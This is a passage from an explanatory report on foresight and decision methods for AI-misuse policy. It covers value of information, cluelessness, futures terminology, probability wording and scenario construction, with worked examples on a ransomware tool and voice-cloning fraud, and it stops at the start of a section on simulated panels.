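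Real studies can give the wrong answer. The agency should pay at most $8.7 million for an investigation that would be right 80% of the time. If publishing were the better choice whether or not the rival tool came out, the investigation would be worth nothing for this decision, however uncertain the agency was about the tool's release.

This gives a stopping rule for known questions, but not for considerations that nobody has thought of. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) require researchers to express every source of uncertainty as a probability distribution. The agency's calculation has no distribution for the possibility that small firms could also use the rival tool. If they could, the agency's own tool might prevent only $5 million of additional damage. Publishing would then be worth 5 − 10 − 7, or −$12 million,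 even if the rival tool came out. The $15 million estimate for perfect information would also be wrong, because it assumed that publishing was worth $33 million in that case.

*I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011) extends the value of information to the results of computation, so that thinking longer has both value and drawbacks. But people must estimate that value before they have done the thinking. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's options and values has a positive expected value. Suppose the agency could publish the tool to everyone or only to vetted security companies, and publishing is worth $1.5 million on average. The agency expects one version to be worth $10 million more than that and the other $10 million less, but doesn't know which. Once it finds out, it can choose the version worth $11.5 million. This is a good argument for reflecting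 before acting, but the agency must still weigh the gain against the attacks that happen while it reflects.

### Different values, different considerations

Whether a consideration is crucial depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that insects are so numerous that, if they are sentient, the effects of our policies on them might outweigh the effects on people. This could completely change the priorities of someone who counts all sentient beings equally, but it is irrelevant to someone who counts only humans.

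The same is true of more ordinary policies. If publishing the agency's tool drove gangs to attack firms abroad, a national agency might report success while an international body saw no overall gain. Anyone who calls a consideration crucial should therefore say which goal it is crucial for.

Bostrom suggests that people unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain over what to do. This prevents one theory from deciding everything, but someone still has to choose the probabilities.

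### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a more general version of the problem "cluelessness". Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes simple from complex cases. In a simple case, helping an elderly woman across the road slightly changes many people's journeys and eventually which children are born. One of those children might become a murderous dictator, but not helping could just as easily have led to that, so the two possibilities cancel in the expected value.

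In a complex case, there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Charities that distribute mosquito nets prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving these children also affects the size of the population, and outside funding may reduce pressure on governments to provide health care. These effects could be good or bad, and larger than the direct benefit. Greaves argues that they don't cancel out, because the arguments on each side are quite different in kind. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction and argues that cluelessness is more of a problem than she believes.

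Greaves explores the idea that people in such cases should hold a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. For the flaw-finding tool, suppose the agency can say only that publishing would add between 10% and 100% of the expected $70 million in gang damage. The value of publishing then ranges from +$33 million to −$30 million. Under one rule that Greaves considers, an action is permissible unless an alternative is better for every probability in the set, so the agency may either publish or not. A panel could help by narrowing the range, since publishing would be better for every probability in the set if the share were certainly below 57%. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) models the problem without such sets, partly because some people find them hard to accept.

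DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also titled *Cluelessness*, goes further and concludes that impartial concern for everyone cannot justify preferring any action to any other. To prefer an action because it is better for everyone, we would need grounds to expect that a fully informed and rational version of ourselves would assign it a higher expected value. DiGiovanni argues that we understand the total consequences of our actions too coarsely to have such grounds. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

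One objection is that the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that each new discovery is evidence about what else we may have missed, and that this evidence is unlikely to be perfectly balanced. Another objection is that we also overlook things in everyday decisions, yet we are not clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that we understand the mechanisms much better in everyday cases and have seen fewer reversals.

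If that answer is right, the argument is a much smaller problem for an agency that wants to reduce ransomware losses next year than for a foundation that wants to improve the whole future. The foundation may never learn whether it helped. The agency can at least compare the losses it expected with the actual losses, though it will still struggle to tell what its plan contributed.

### Acting in the meantime

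*Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes models in which people first choose a menu of options and later pick from it. The less aware they are of the relevant possibilities, the more flexibility they prefer. The agency could similarly run a trial in which it lends its tool to 50 security companies and keeps the power to end their access. Suppose the trial would gain $8 million if the rival tool came out and lose $2 million if it didn't. At even odds, it would be worth $3 million, twice the $1.5 million from publishing at once. The agency could also still publish the tool after the trial, whereas it could not withdraw the tool once it was published.

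Waiting can also do permanent harm, because a firm cannot recover secrets that a gang steals and sells during the trial. Keeping the tool under control is therefore not necessarily the more reversible option.

Bostrom's first advice is to avoid acting hastily, especially in ways we cannot undo, and to invest in more analysis. He also suggests that a new argument should usually change our estimates less than it first seems to, because further arguments may follow. The point about gangs lowered the value of publishing by $70 million, from $40 million to −$30 million. If the agency expected later arguments to cancel half of that drop on average, it would lower its estimate by only $35 million, to $5 million, and publishing would still be slightly better than keeping the tool private. But the agency would be guessing at one half unless it had kept a record of how earlier arguments held up.

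When the long-term effects remain unclear, Bostrom recommends giving more weight to near-term goals and building society's capacity to deliberate wisely. He concedes that another crucial consideration could show that even this is a mistake.

DiGiovanni proposes research on which forecasting methods work best under these conditions. Researchers could test the methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates, and see which remain reliable as the rate rises.

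## The vocabulary for describing possible futures

People looking for crucial considerations have to discuss events that may never happen, and futurists have developed a vocabulary for this. Several of the terms sound interchangeable, but a team that mistakes a scenario for a forecast may prepare for only one future.

### Ten terms in one example

Suppose a government team is studying voice-cloning fraud, in which criminals use AI to imitate a victim's relative or manager on the phone and ask for money. The figures and events in the table are invented.

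| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | A pattern of change over time | Reported cases rose from 4,000 in 2024 to 6,000 in 2025 and 9,000 in 2026. |
| Projection | What would follow if stated assumptions held | If cases keep growing by 50% a year, there will be about 45,600 in 2030. |
| Forecast | A claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability | There is a 60% chance of more than 30,000 cases in 2030. |
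| Driver | A factor whose development shapes the future under study | The cost of making a convincing imitation |
| Critical uncertainty | A driver that matters greatly and whose outcome is very uncertain | Whether phone companies find a reliable way to verify callers |
| Weak signal | An early, ambiguous sign of change | One bank hears of a cloned "son" who chatted with a customer every week for two months before asking for money. |
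| Wild card | An unlikely event with a very large impact | A fake call from a central bank governor starts a run on several banks. |
| Branching point | An event or decision after which the future could take different paths | Parliament votes in 2028 on whether banks must refund victims. |
| Signpost | An observable sign, chosen in advance, that the world is moving towards a particular scenario | Two large banks stop taking payment instructions by phone. |
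| Scenario | A coherent description of one possible future or one path to it | By 2030 nobody trusts a voice on the phone, banks use only apps and branches, and criminals imitate bank staff on video instead. |

If cases fell, the team's forecast would look poor, but its projection would still be correct, because it described only what 50% growth would lead to. Similarly, extending the recent growth in reported cybercrime losses to 2031 gave a projection, while the expert panel's figures for slow and rapid AI progress were forecasts. *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024), a British guide for policymakers, says that most forecasting models assume a fixed view of how a system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. For example, the team can't use a growth rate to predict what criminals will do once banks stop trusting phone calls.

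In the toolkit's terms, a trend becomes a driver when it acts on the problem under study. Population ageing is a trend, and it is a driver of voice-cloning fraud only if age affects who falls for it. The toolkit's term for a driver with a large impact and a certain outcome is "predetermined element". If the team is sure that cloning will become almost free, it should assume this in every scenario and vary only the critical uncertainties. Misuse can be a critical uncertainty. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has six, and the one on security includes how effectively malicious actors will exploit AI.

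People notice a weak signal before they know what it means, but choose a signpost because they have already decided what it would mean. A branching point, unlike other uncertainties, happens on a particular occasion. Future Fabulators, an online collection of scenario methods, quotes advice from Britain's Horizon Scanning Centre that scenarios looking up to five years ahead should be built around turning points known in advance, such as elections.

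The collection also quotes the futurist Joseph Coates, who complained that forecasts are hard to tell from other scenarios unless someone labels them. A story about 2030 reads much the same whether its writer expects it to happen or only finds it worth considering.

### The futures cone

The futures cone is a diagram that starts at the present and widens with time because more futures are conceivable further ahead. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) describes how it developed. In 1978, Norman Henchey distinguished possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. Charles Taylor drew a "cone of plausibility" for the US Army War College in 1990, and Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold used a cone to show Henchey's classes in 1994. Voros, an Australian foresight scholar, began using the diagram in 2000 and later added more classes.

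In his version, the four original classes have these meanings:

- **Possible** futures might happen, perhaps with knowledge that nobody has yet.
- **Plausible** futures could happen, given our current understanding of nature and society.
- **Probable** futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends lead to them.
- **Preferable** futures are those that we think should happen.

Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferable futures can fall anywhere in the cone. The fraud team might think it probable that cases will rise, and plausible that banks will stop using the phone. A device that detects every cloned voice without error might be possible but would need a discovery nobody has made. The team might prefer a future with such a device to either of the others.

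Voros places a single "projected" future, the continuation of the past, at the centre of the cone, and "preposterous" futures, which people think could never happen, near its edge. He added this outer class because some people vehemently refuse to consider certain ideas. The classes depend on what people believe now, so an event's class can change. The first Moon landing moved through most of them, from preposterous to projected, before it happened.

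A facilitator can use the classes to decide how speculative a discussion should be. Voros notes that asking "what preposterously 'impossible' things might happen?" sets a different tone from asking what will probably occur in the next 12 months. Wild cards can come from any class outside the probable one, including futures that nobody has imagined.

### Does "plausible" mean more than "not too improbable"?

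Scenario planners usually ask for plausible futures because they think probabilities make people rely too much on the past. But *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (van der Helm, 2006) observes that practitioners often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably. If "plausible" means only "not too improbable", the planners are still using probability, with an unstated cut-off.

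Others give "plausibility" a distinct meaning. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if enough evidence exists to consider it "occurrable". Urueña, in *Understanding “plausibility”*, agrees that there is no consensus on the definition but argues that the idea both limits which scenarios a group accepts and helps the group anticipate futures it would otherwise have missed.

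A scenario can be plausible but improbable. Suppose a fraud gang is about to move to one of 50 countries, each equally likely. A story about its move to any one of them could be entirely plausible, even though each country has only a 2% chance. We can judge a story plausible if it has a mechanism that fits what we know, but to judge its probability we also have to compare it with the alternatives.

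*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people keep these ideas apart in practice. The 264 participants, all university graduates, saw diagrams of the drivers behind COVID-19 deaths in England and British house prices, along with figures for August 2021. They then gave a high and a low value for each quantity at a later date. The researchers asked some for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones.

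For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for deaths. When the researchers asked what the two words meant, participants also interpreted them similarly.

The participants were members of the public working alone online, so experts who discuss the word "plausible" in a workshop might use it differently. The result for "surprising" deaths also depended heavily on a few enormous answers, and a wider range is not necessarily more accurate. Still, a facilitator who wants extreme outcomes would probably do better to ask for surprising values than for plausible ones.

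### Three types of scenario

Lena Börjeson and colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), sort scenarios by what the user wants to know:

| Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | How many cases will there be in 2030 if banks have to refund victims? |
| Explorative | What can happen? | How might criminals adapt if nobody trusts phone calls? |
| Normative | How can a specific target be reached? | What would it take to halve losses by 2030? |

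Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios each come in two kinds. A predictive scenario can be a forecast of the most likely development or a "what-if" study of what would follow a specified event. Explorative scenarios cover either external factors that the user can't control or the results of the user's own strategies. Normative scenarios are "preserving" if the target can be reached by adjusting the present system, and "transforming" if the system itself has to change.

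Murray and colleagues' ransomware panel answered what-if questions. A search for crucial considerations is mainly explorative. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) chose explorative scenarios for *Anticipating Impacts*, asking 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators to write short stories about how generative AI might harm the news five years later.

Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way, though they acknowledge that early scenario writers such as Kahn and Wiener would have excluded them. Confusing the three types can lead to bad decisions. If a minister mistakes a normative scenario in which losses halve by 2030 for a prediction, the ministry may not pay for the measures needed to halve them.

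### Sherman Kent's problem

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

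Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed that analysts give such words numerical meanings. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. American analysts now use a scale of this kind from a 2015 directive, and British analysts use one called the Probability Yardstick.

| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
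|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

An event with a 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British probability scale but "unlikely" on the American one. The British scale has gaps between the ranges for its terms, which discourage arguments about whether a chance is 54% or 56%.

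The scales suit common kinds of misuse better than rare ones. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, which means at least 95% on the yardstick. But a British analyst would have to call both the 0.3% and the 1.5% annual epidemic risks from the 2025 biorisk study a "remote chance", and the American scale doesn't cover the lower figure.

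Publishing a scale for probability terms doesn't ensure that readers use it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. In 2012 David Budescu and colleagues reported an experiment in which members of the public read sentences from IPCC reports. Readers consistently took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their interpretations varied with their views on climate change. They understood the terms more consistently when the researchers printed the numbers beside the words.

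Specialists also disagree about what probability words mean. Members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board were once asked to assign probabilities to words proposed for guidelines on cancer risk. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of about 10,000, and some members called probabilities "likely" that others called "not likely". Organisers who want to compare experts' judgements should therefore ask for numbers, and writers who prefer words should put the numbers next to them.

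### Why a more convincing story can be less probable

Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Every added detail that might be false therefore makes a story less probable, but it may also make the story easier to picture and believe. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the more detailed story to be more probable.

Consider the claim that a certain large bank will stop taking payment instructions by phone by 2030. A scenario writer might explain how this comes about:

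1. Criminals clone a finance director's voice and steal £50 million from a company (30%).
2. After that theft, Parliament makes banks refund victims (50%).
3. Facing that cost, the bank stops taking instructions by phone (60%).

As with the steps of a cyberattack, each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened, so the probability of the whole story is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09

or 9%. If there is also an 18% chance that the bank abandons the phone in some other way, for instance to save money, the probability of the plain claim is 27%. It is three times as probable as the story, although the story gives a reason to believe it. The product falls quickly even when every step is likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given those before it, has only an 11% chance of being true throughout.

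Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this mistake among professionals at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though its scenario could not happen without the suspension that the first group was judging.

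Critics, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argue that some people who make this mistake take "probable" in an everyday sense, such as "believable". Far fewer make it when researchers ask how many cases out of 100 would fit each description. Facilitators could therefore ask in how many of 100 possible futures the bank abandons the phone, and in how many of those it does so after a £50 million theft. The criticism also suggests that people's sense of plausibility can't just be a rough estimate of probability, because detail can increase plausibility while reducing probability.

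A vivid story may also make people overlook the alternatives. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram omitted several major causes, people should have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they added far too little. A group that has spent a day on the £50 million theft may similarly forget that the bank could abandon the phone just to save money.

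Detail is still useful in explorative work because specific stories help people notice consequences, even though a story's vividness is no guide to its likelihood. Kieslich and colleagues asked for stories that were specific, creative, believable and plausible, and paid a bonus for the best ones.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Official AI scenarios usually come without probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes all four of the OECD's scenarios as plausible and assigns them no probabilities because the future of AI is so uncertain. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as outside the scope of its report.

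The best-known argument about whether scenarios should come with probabilities concerned the climate. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for future emissions without saying which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts don't supply probabilities, less informed users will make up their own. A reader who sees four scenarios without probabilities may well assume each has a 25% chance. If one of them is a wild card with a 0.1% chance, preparing for it as if it had a 25% chance could use up money that would prevent much more harm elsewhere.

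Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can estimate the probability of a given emissions path the way natural scientists estimate measurement errors. The same objection applies to AI policy. The British scenarios assume that the UK government does not intervene, so that officials can test policies against them. Any probability assigned to one of these scenarios would therefore be conditional on that assumption.

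A more basic objection is that probabilities add up to 100% only when the list of outcomes is complete and no two can happen together. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s partly for this reason. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of its five scenarios or move from one to another, so the question of which one will happen has no clear answer. Analysts can complete the list with an "other" category, but Derbyshire and colleagues point out that acknowledging unknown outcomes does not stop them from surprising us.

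The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel attached percentages to broad scenarios by asking its members what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports average answers of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The question will have a definite answer, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) objects that the panel's report presented these percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios. An expert certain that exactly 23% of members would choose rapid progress would answer 23%, but would also be certain that most members would not choose it.

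Some scholars reject a strict choice between plausibility and probability. Ramírez and Selin, in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue for combining the two in more varied ways. The philosopher Gregor Betz finds typical mistakes on both sides, with some people quantifying uncertainty without good grounds and others overlooking relevant possibilities.

The objections apply most strongly to giving a probability to a whole story, and much less to giving one to a clearly defined event within it. The fraud team could leave its scenario about distrust of the phone without a number but still ask experts how likely it is that most large banks will stop taking instructions by phone by 2030. A rough answer may be enough to make a decision. If a new way to verify customers costs £20 million and would save £100 million if the banks stop, and nothing otherwise, it is worth buying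 when the chance is above 20%. Expert estimates ranging from 30% to 70% would all support buying it.

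## Constructing scenarios from uncertain factors

The government team studying voice-cloning fraud has a list of drivers and now wants a small set of scenarios for 2030. It could build them with a two-by-two matrix, morphological analysis or cross-impact balance. All three methods combine the possible outcomes of uncertain drivers, but they differ in how many drivers they can handle and in their rules for choosing which combinations to keep.

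| Method | What experts provide | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two matrix | A vote on the most important uncertainties | Four futures | A driver left off the axes changes the conclusion |
| Morphological analysis | The possible states of each factor, and the pairs that can't occur together | All combinations without a forbidden pair | Too many remain, so someone has to choose among them |
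| Cross-impact balance | Scores for how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others | Combinations whose parts support one another | A few doubtful scores decide the result |

### The two-by-two matrix

The team first ranks its drivers by impact and uncertainty. Here are some invented scores out of five:

| Driver | Impact | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether phone companies can verify callers | 5 | 5 |
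| Who bears the losses | 5 | 4 |
| Whether countries cooperate against fraud | 4 | 4 |
| Whether banks take payment instructions by phone | 4 | 3 |
| The cost of a convincing imitation | 5 | 1 |
| Population ageing | 2 | 1 |

Cloning will almost certainly be cheap, so it is cheap in every scenario. The two highest-ranked uncertainties become the axes:

| | Banks bear the losses | Victims bear the losses |
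|---|---|---|
| **Most calls verified** | Banks pay phone companies to check callers, and criminals move to video. | Fraud is rare, but the few people it fools lose their savings. |
| **Few calls verified** | Banks hold up large payments for days, and customers complain. | Families agree on passwords, and many older people stop answering the phone. |

The British worksheet *Scenarios* fits this into a workshop of just over three hours. Participants start with at least ten critical uncertainties and describe each as a line between two opposite outcomes. They sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for the most significant one in each. They then spend 15 minutes on each future and name it. The worksheet warns facilitators not to give their preferred future a positive name.

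The method is quick and easy to explain, but the scenarios depend heavily on the vote. If five uncertainties fall into each category, there are 25 possible pairs of axes, and the workshop explores only one. Koessler and Schuett point out that scenario analysis gives no guidance on how to choose and combine the driving forces, so the result depends largely on who takes part.

An axis can also combine several drivers into one. The worksheet's pandemic example has an axis that runs from a short pandemic with decisive responses, fast vaccine development and no recurrence to a long one with indecisive responses, slow vaccine development and recurrence. This axis leaves out a pandemic in which vaccines arrive quickly but the disease keeps coming back.

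Leaving out a third driver can reverse a decision. Suppose the team is considering a £30 million police unit to pursue fraudsters abroad. This table shows how much fraud the unit would prevent in each future:

| Future | Little cooperation between countries | Broad cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls verified, banks pay | £2 million | £10 million |
| Calls verified, victims pay | £4 million | £20 million |
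| Calls not verified, banks pay | £8 million | £50 million |
| Calls not verified, victims pay | £12 million | £90 million |

If everyone in the workshop assumes today's low level of cooperation, the team will confidently reject the unit because it loses money in all four futures. But the unit would be worth buying in two of those futures if cooperation were broad. The writers may also vary cooperation without noticing, for example by assuming more of it in the futures they like. Readers then can't tell which driver made those futures better.

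Adding the third driver as an axis gives eight futures, and five drivers with two outcomes each give 32. A matrix has room for only two drivers, but *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 catalogue of methods for managing AI risk, suggests varying five in scenarios about the most advanced AI: capability, ownership, safety, usage and the geopolitical context.

### Morphological analysis

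Morphological analysis keeps all the factors. Several people seem to have developed it independently around 1970, according to lecture slides by Weimer-Jehle, a scenario researcher at the University of Stuttgart. The team lists a few possible states for each factor:

| Factor | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller verification | None | Domestic calls only | Nearly all calls |
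| Who bears the losses | Victims | Shared | Banks |
| Payment instructions by phone | Accepted | Accepted with a second check | Refused |
| Fraudsters | Individuals | Small gangs | Large operations abroad |
| Cooperation between countries | Little | Regional | Broad |

A scenario takes one state from each row, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. Nobody wants to read 243 stories, but experts can check the pairs. Five factors form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of states, which makes 90 judgements. Suppose the experts rule out five:

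| Pair ruled out | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Large operations abroad, broad cooperation | Police would close them down | 216 |
| Nearly all calls verified, phone instructions refused | Banks would have no reason to refuse | 192 |
| Nearly all calls verified, little cooperation | Checking foreign calls requires foreign phone companies | 174 |
| Nearly all calls verified, regional cooperation | Same | 156 |
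| No verification, phone instructions accepted unchecked | Anyone could empty an account | 132 |

The first exclusion removes 27 combinations, because the other three factors can combine in 27 ways. Later exclusions remove fewer, because earlier ones have already removed some of the same combinations. Five of the 90 possible exclusions cut the set by nearly half.

They also change the mix of combinations. Nearly all calls were verified in 81 of the original combinations, a third of the total, but in only 12 of the 132 that remain. None of those 12 includes large operations abroad. Nobody ruled out that pair directly, but verifying nearly all calls requires broad cooperation, which rules out large operations.

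Some contradictions appear only when three states are combined. Banks might bear all the losses, accept phone instructions unchecked, or face large operations abroad. Any two of these states could coexist, but if all three held, banks would soon start checking the instructions. Ruling out this triplet removes only two more combinations, leaving 130.

The team still has to reduce 130 combinations to a handful, usually by grouping similar ones and picking an example from each group. This again relies on the judgement that the method was supposed to constrain, although the team can now list the combinations it left out.

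### Ten futures from nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios for policymakers. The researchers began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. They kept nine that were as causally independent as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether guardrails can prevent large-scale misuse, defined as misuse that kills over a million people, causes over $100 billion in damage or shifts election results by more than 3%. Others are whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether powerful open-weight models are available.

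Nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The researchers ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that they thought were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they dropped futures in which the United States and China race for AI dominance but AI can't speed up AI research, because they doubted that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without such gains. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives and wrote them year by year. In one, *Decentralised Mayhem*, AI-driven cyberattacks lead to an urgent effort to build closed models for defence.

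Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the stories. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that it could instead settle into a long standoff, so the published set has both endings.

CFG left out any future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It did so because futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policy and the set had to stay manageable, "not because it is unlikely." This exclusion alone rules out 128 of the 512 combinations. A policymaker deciding whether to restrict open-weight models would therefore see them only in futures with large-scale misuse, and would have no scenario in which the restriction is a mistake.

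Exclusions also depend on exact definitions. The researchers ruled out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. But they define a narrow lead as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another, so readers can't be sure which scenarios they removed.

CFG considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. It also excluded experts with direct industry ties, to keep commercial interests out. This is a drawback for scenarios about misuse, since AI companies see attempts to misuse their systems that outsiders don't. The researchers acknowledge that they left out most effects on particular sectors and added events from the last months before April 2025 without another structured round of outside comments.

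### Cross-impact balance

A pairwise check shows only whether two states can coexist. It doesn't show whether anything would keep them in place. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes a method he developed in 2001 to answer that question. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the rest of the scenario. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state would receive a higher total than the chosen one:

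Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every factor j and every state l

Here zᵢ is the chosen state of factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for its effect on state l of factor j.

We can work through the fraud question by hand with three factors that have two states each. The scores are invented. Each row shows the effect of one state on the states in the columns:

| | Calls verified | Not verified | Banks pay | Victims pay | Phone accepted | Phone refused |
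|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calls verified** | – | – | −1 | +1 | +3 | −3 |
| **Not verified** | – | – | +1 | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| **Banks pay** | +2 | −2 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| **Victims pay** | −2 | +2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Phone accepted** | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| **Phone refused** | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | – | – |

For example, banks that bear the losses will pay phone companies to verify calls (+2). If banks accept instructions by phone, Parliament is more likely to make them bear the losses (+2).

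In the scenario where calls are verified, victims pay and banks accept the phone, verification gets −2 from "victims pay" and +1 from "phone accepted", a total of −1. No verification gets +2 − 1 = +1. The scenario is inconsistent because the alternative scores higher. The banks can afford verification but don't have enough reason to pay for it.

The next table gives the total for each chosen state in all eight scenarios. In this example, the alternative state always has the same total with the opposite sign, so a scenario is consistent if none of its totals is negative.

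| Scenario | Verification | Losses | Phone | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, banks pay, accepted | +3 | +1 | +2 | Yes |
| Verified, banks pay, refused | +1 | −3 | −2 | No |
| Verified, victims pay, accepted | −1 | −1 | +4 | No |
| Verified, victims pay, refused | −3 | +3 | −4 | No |
| Not verified, banks pay, accepted | −3 | +3 | −4 | No |
| Not verified, banks pay, refused | −1 | −1 | +4 | No |
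| Not verified, victims pay, accepted | +1 | −3 | −2 | No |
| Not verified, victims pay, refused | +3 | +1 | +2 | Yes |

Two scenarios remain. In the better one, banks pay for fraud, so they make sure that calls are verified and can keep using the phone. In the worse one, nobody funds verification, banks abandon the phone, and victims bear the remaining losses. The earlier exclusions would have left four of the eight scenarios, because they ruled out only those where banks refuse the phone even though calls are verified, or accept it even though calls are unverified. The other two futures in the two-by-two matrix are inconsistent under these scores. In one, calls are verified but victims pay, and in the other, banks pay but calls are not verified.

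Inconsistent scenarios can still happen. If Parliament passed a refund law tomorrow, banks would pay for losses from unverified calls until phone companies had built a system to verify them. An inconsistent scenario is under pressure to change, but that change could take years. A consistent scenario isn't necessarily likely, since the scores are not probabilities.

The result can also depend on a single judgement. Suppose the experts decide that accepting the phone has no effect on who pays, and change that row's +2 and −2 to zero. "Banks pay" then totals −1, so the better scenario fails and only the worse one is left. A team should therefore test its most doubtful scores by changing them one at a time before telling a minister that only one future is consistent.

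Cross-impact balance can reduce a large set of combinations to a few. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances can each agree, disagree or be indifferent about a public issue, which again makes 243 combinations. Given the scores for who influences whom, only two are consistent. Either everyone is indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly.

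Analysts can look for consistent scenarios by starting from any scenario and repeatedly moving every factor to its highest-scoring state. From one of Weimer-Jehle's starting points, this reaches a consistent scenario after five steps. In the fraud example, starting from "verified, victims pay, accepted" leads to an endless loop through that scenario and two other inconsistent ones. Changing only the first inconsistent factor each time leads to the better scenario. The same scenarios are consistent under both rules, but where a given start leads depends on the scores and an assumption about timing. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) adds a way to calculate how hard it is to push a system from one consistent scenario to another, and finds that the difficulty can depend on the direction. This would help a team that expects the worse scenario and wants to know what would move the system out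 of it.

*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* applied the method to the IPCC's emissions scenarios from 2000, found gaps in them, and warned that writing storylines without a systematic check could artificially narrow the range of futures considered.

The main practical limit is the number of scores, because people have to supply them all by judgement. Three factors with two states each need 24 scores, five factors with three states need 180, and 15 factors with three states need 1,890. Checking the combinations is easy for a computer, even when there are many. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of global crises with ten factors of three to five states each, which allows at least 59,049 combinations. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a research group in Stuttgart, maintains a program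 for the checking called ScenarioWizard.

### Simulated panels that fill in the scores

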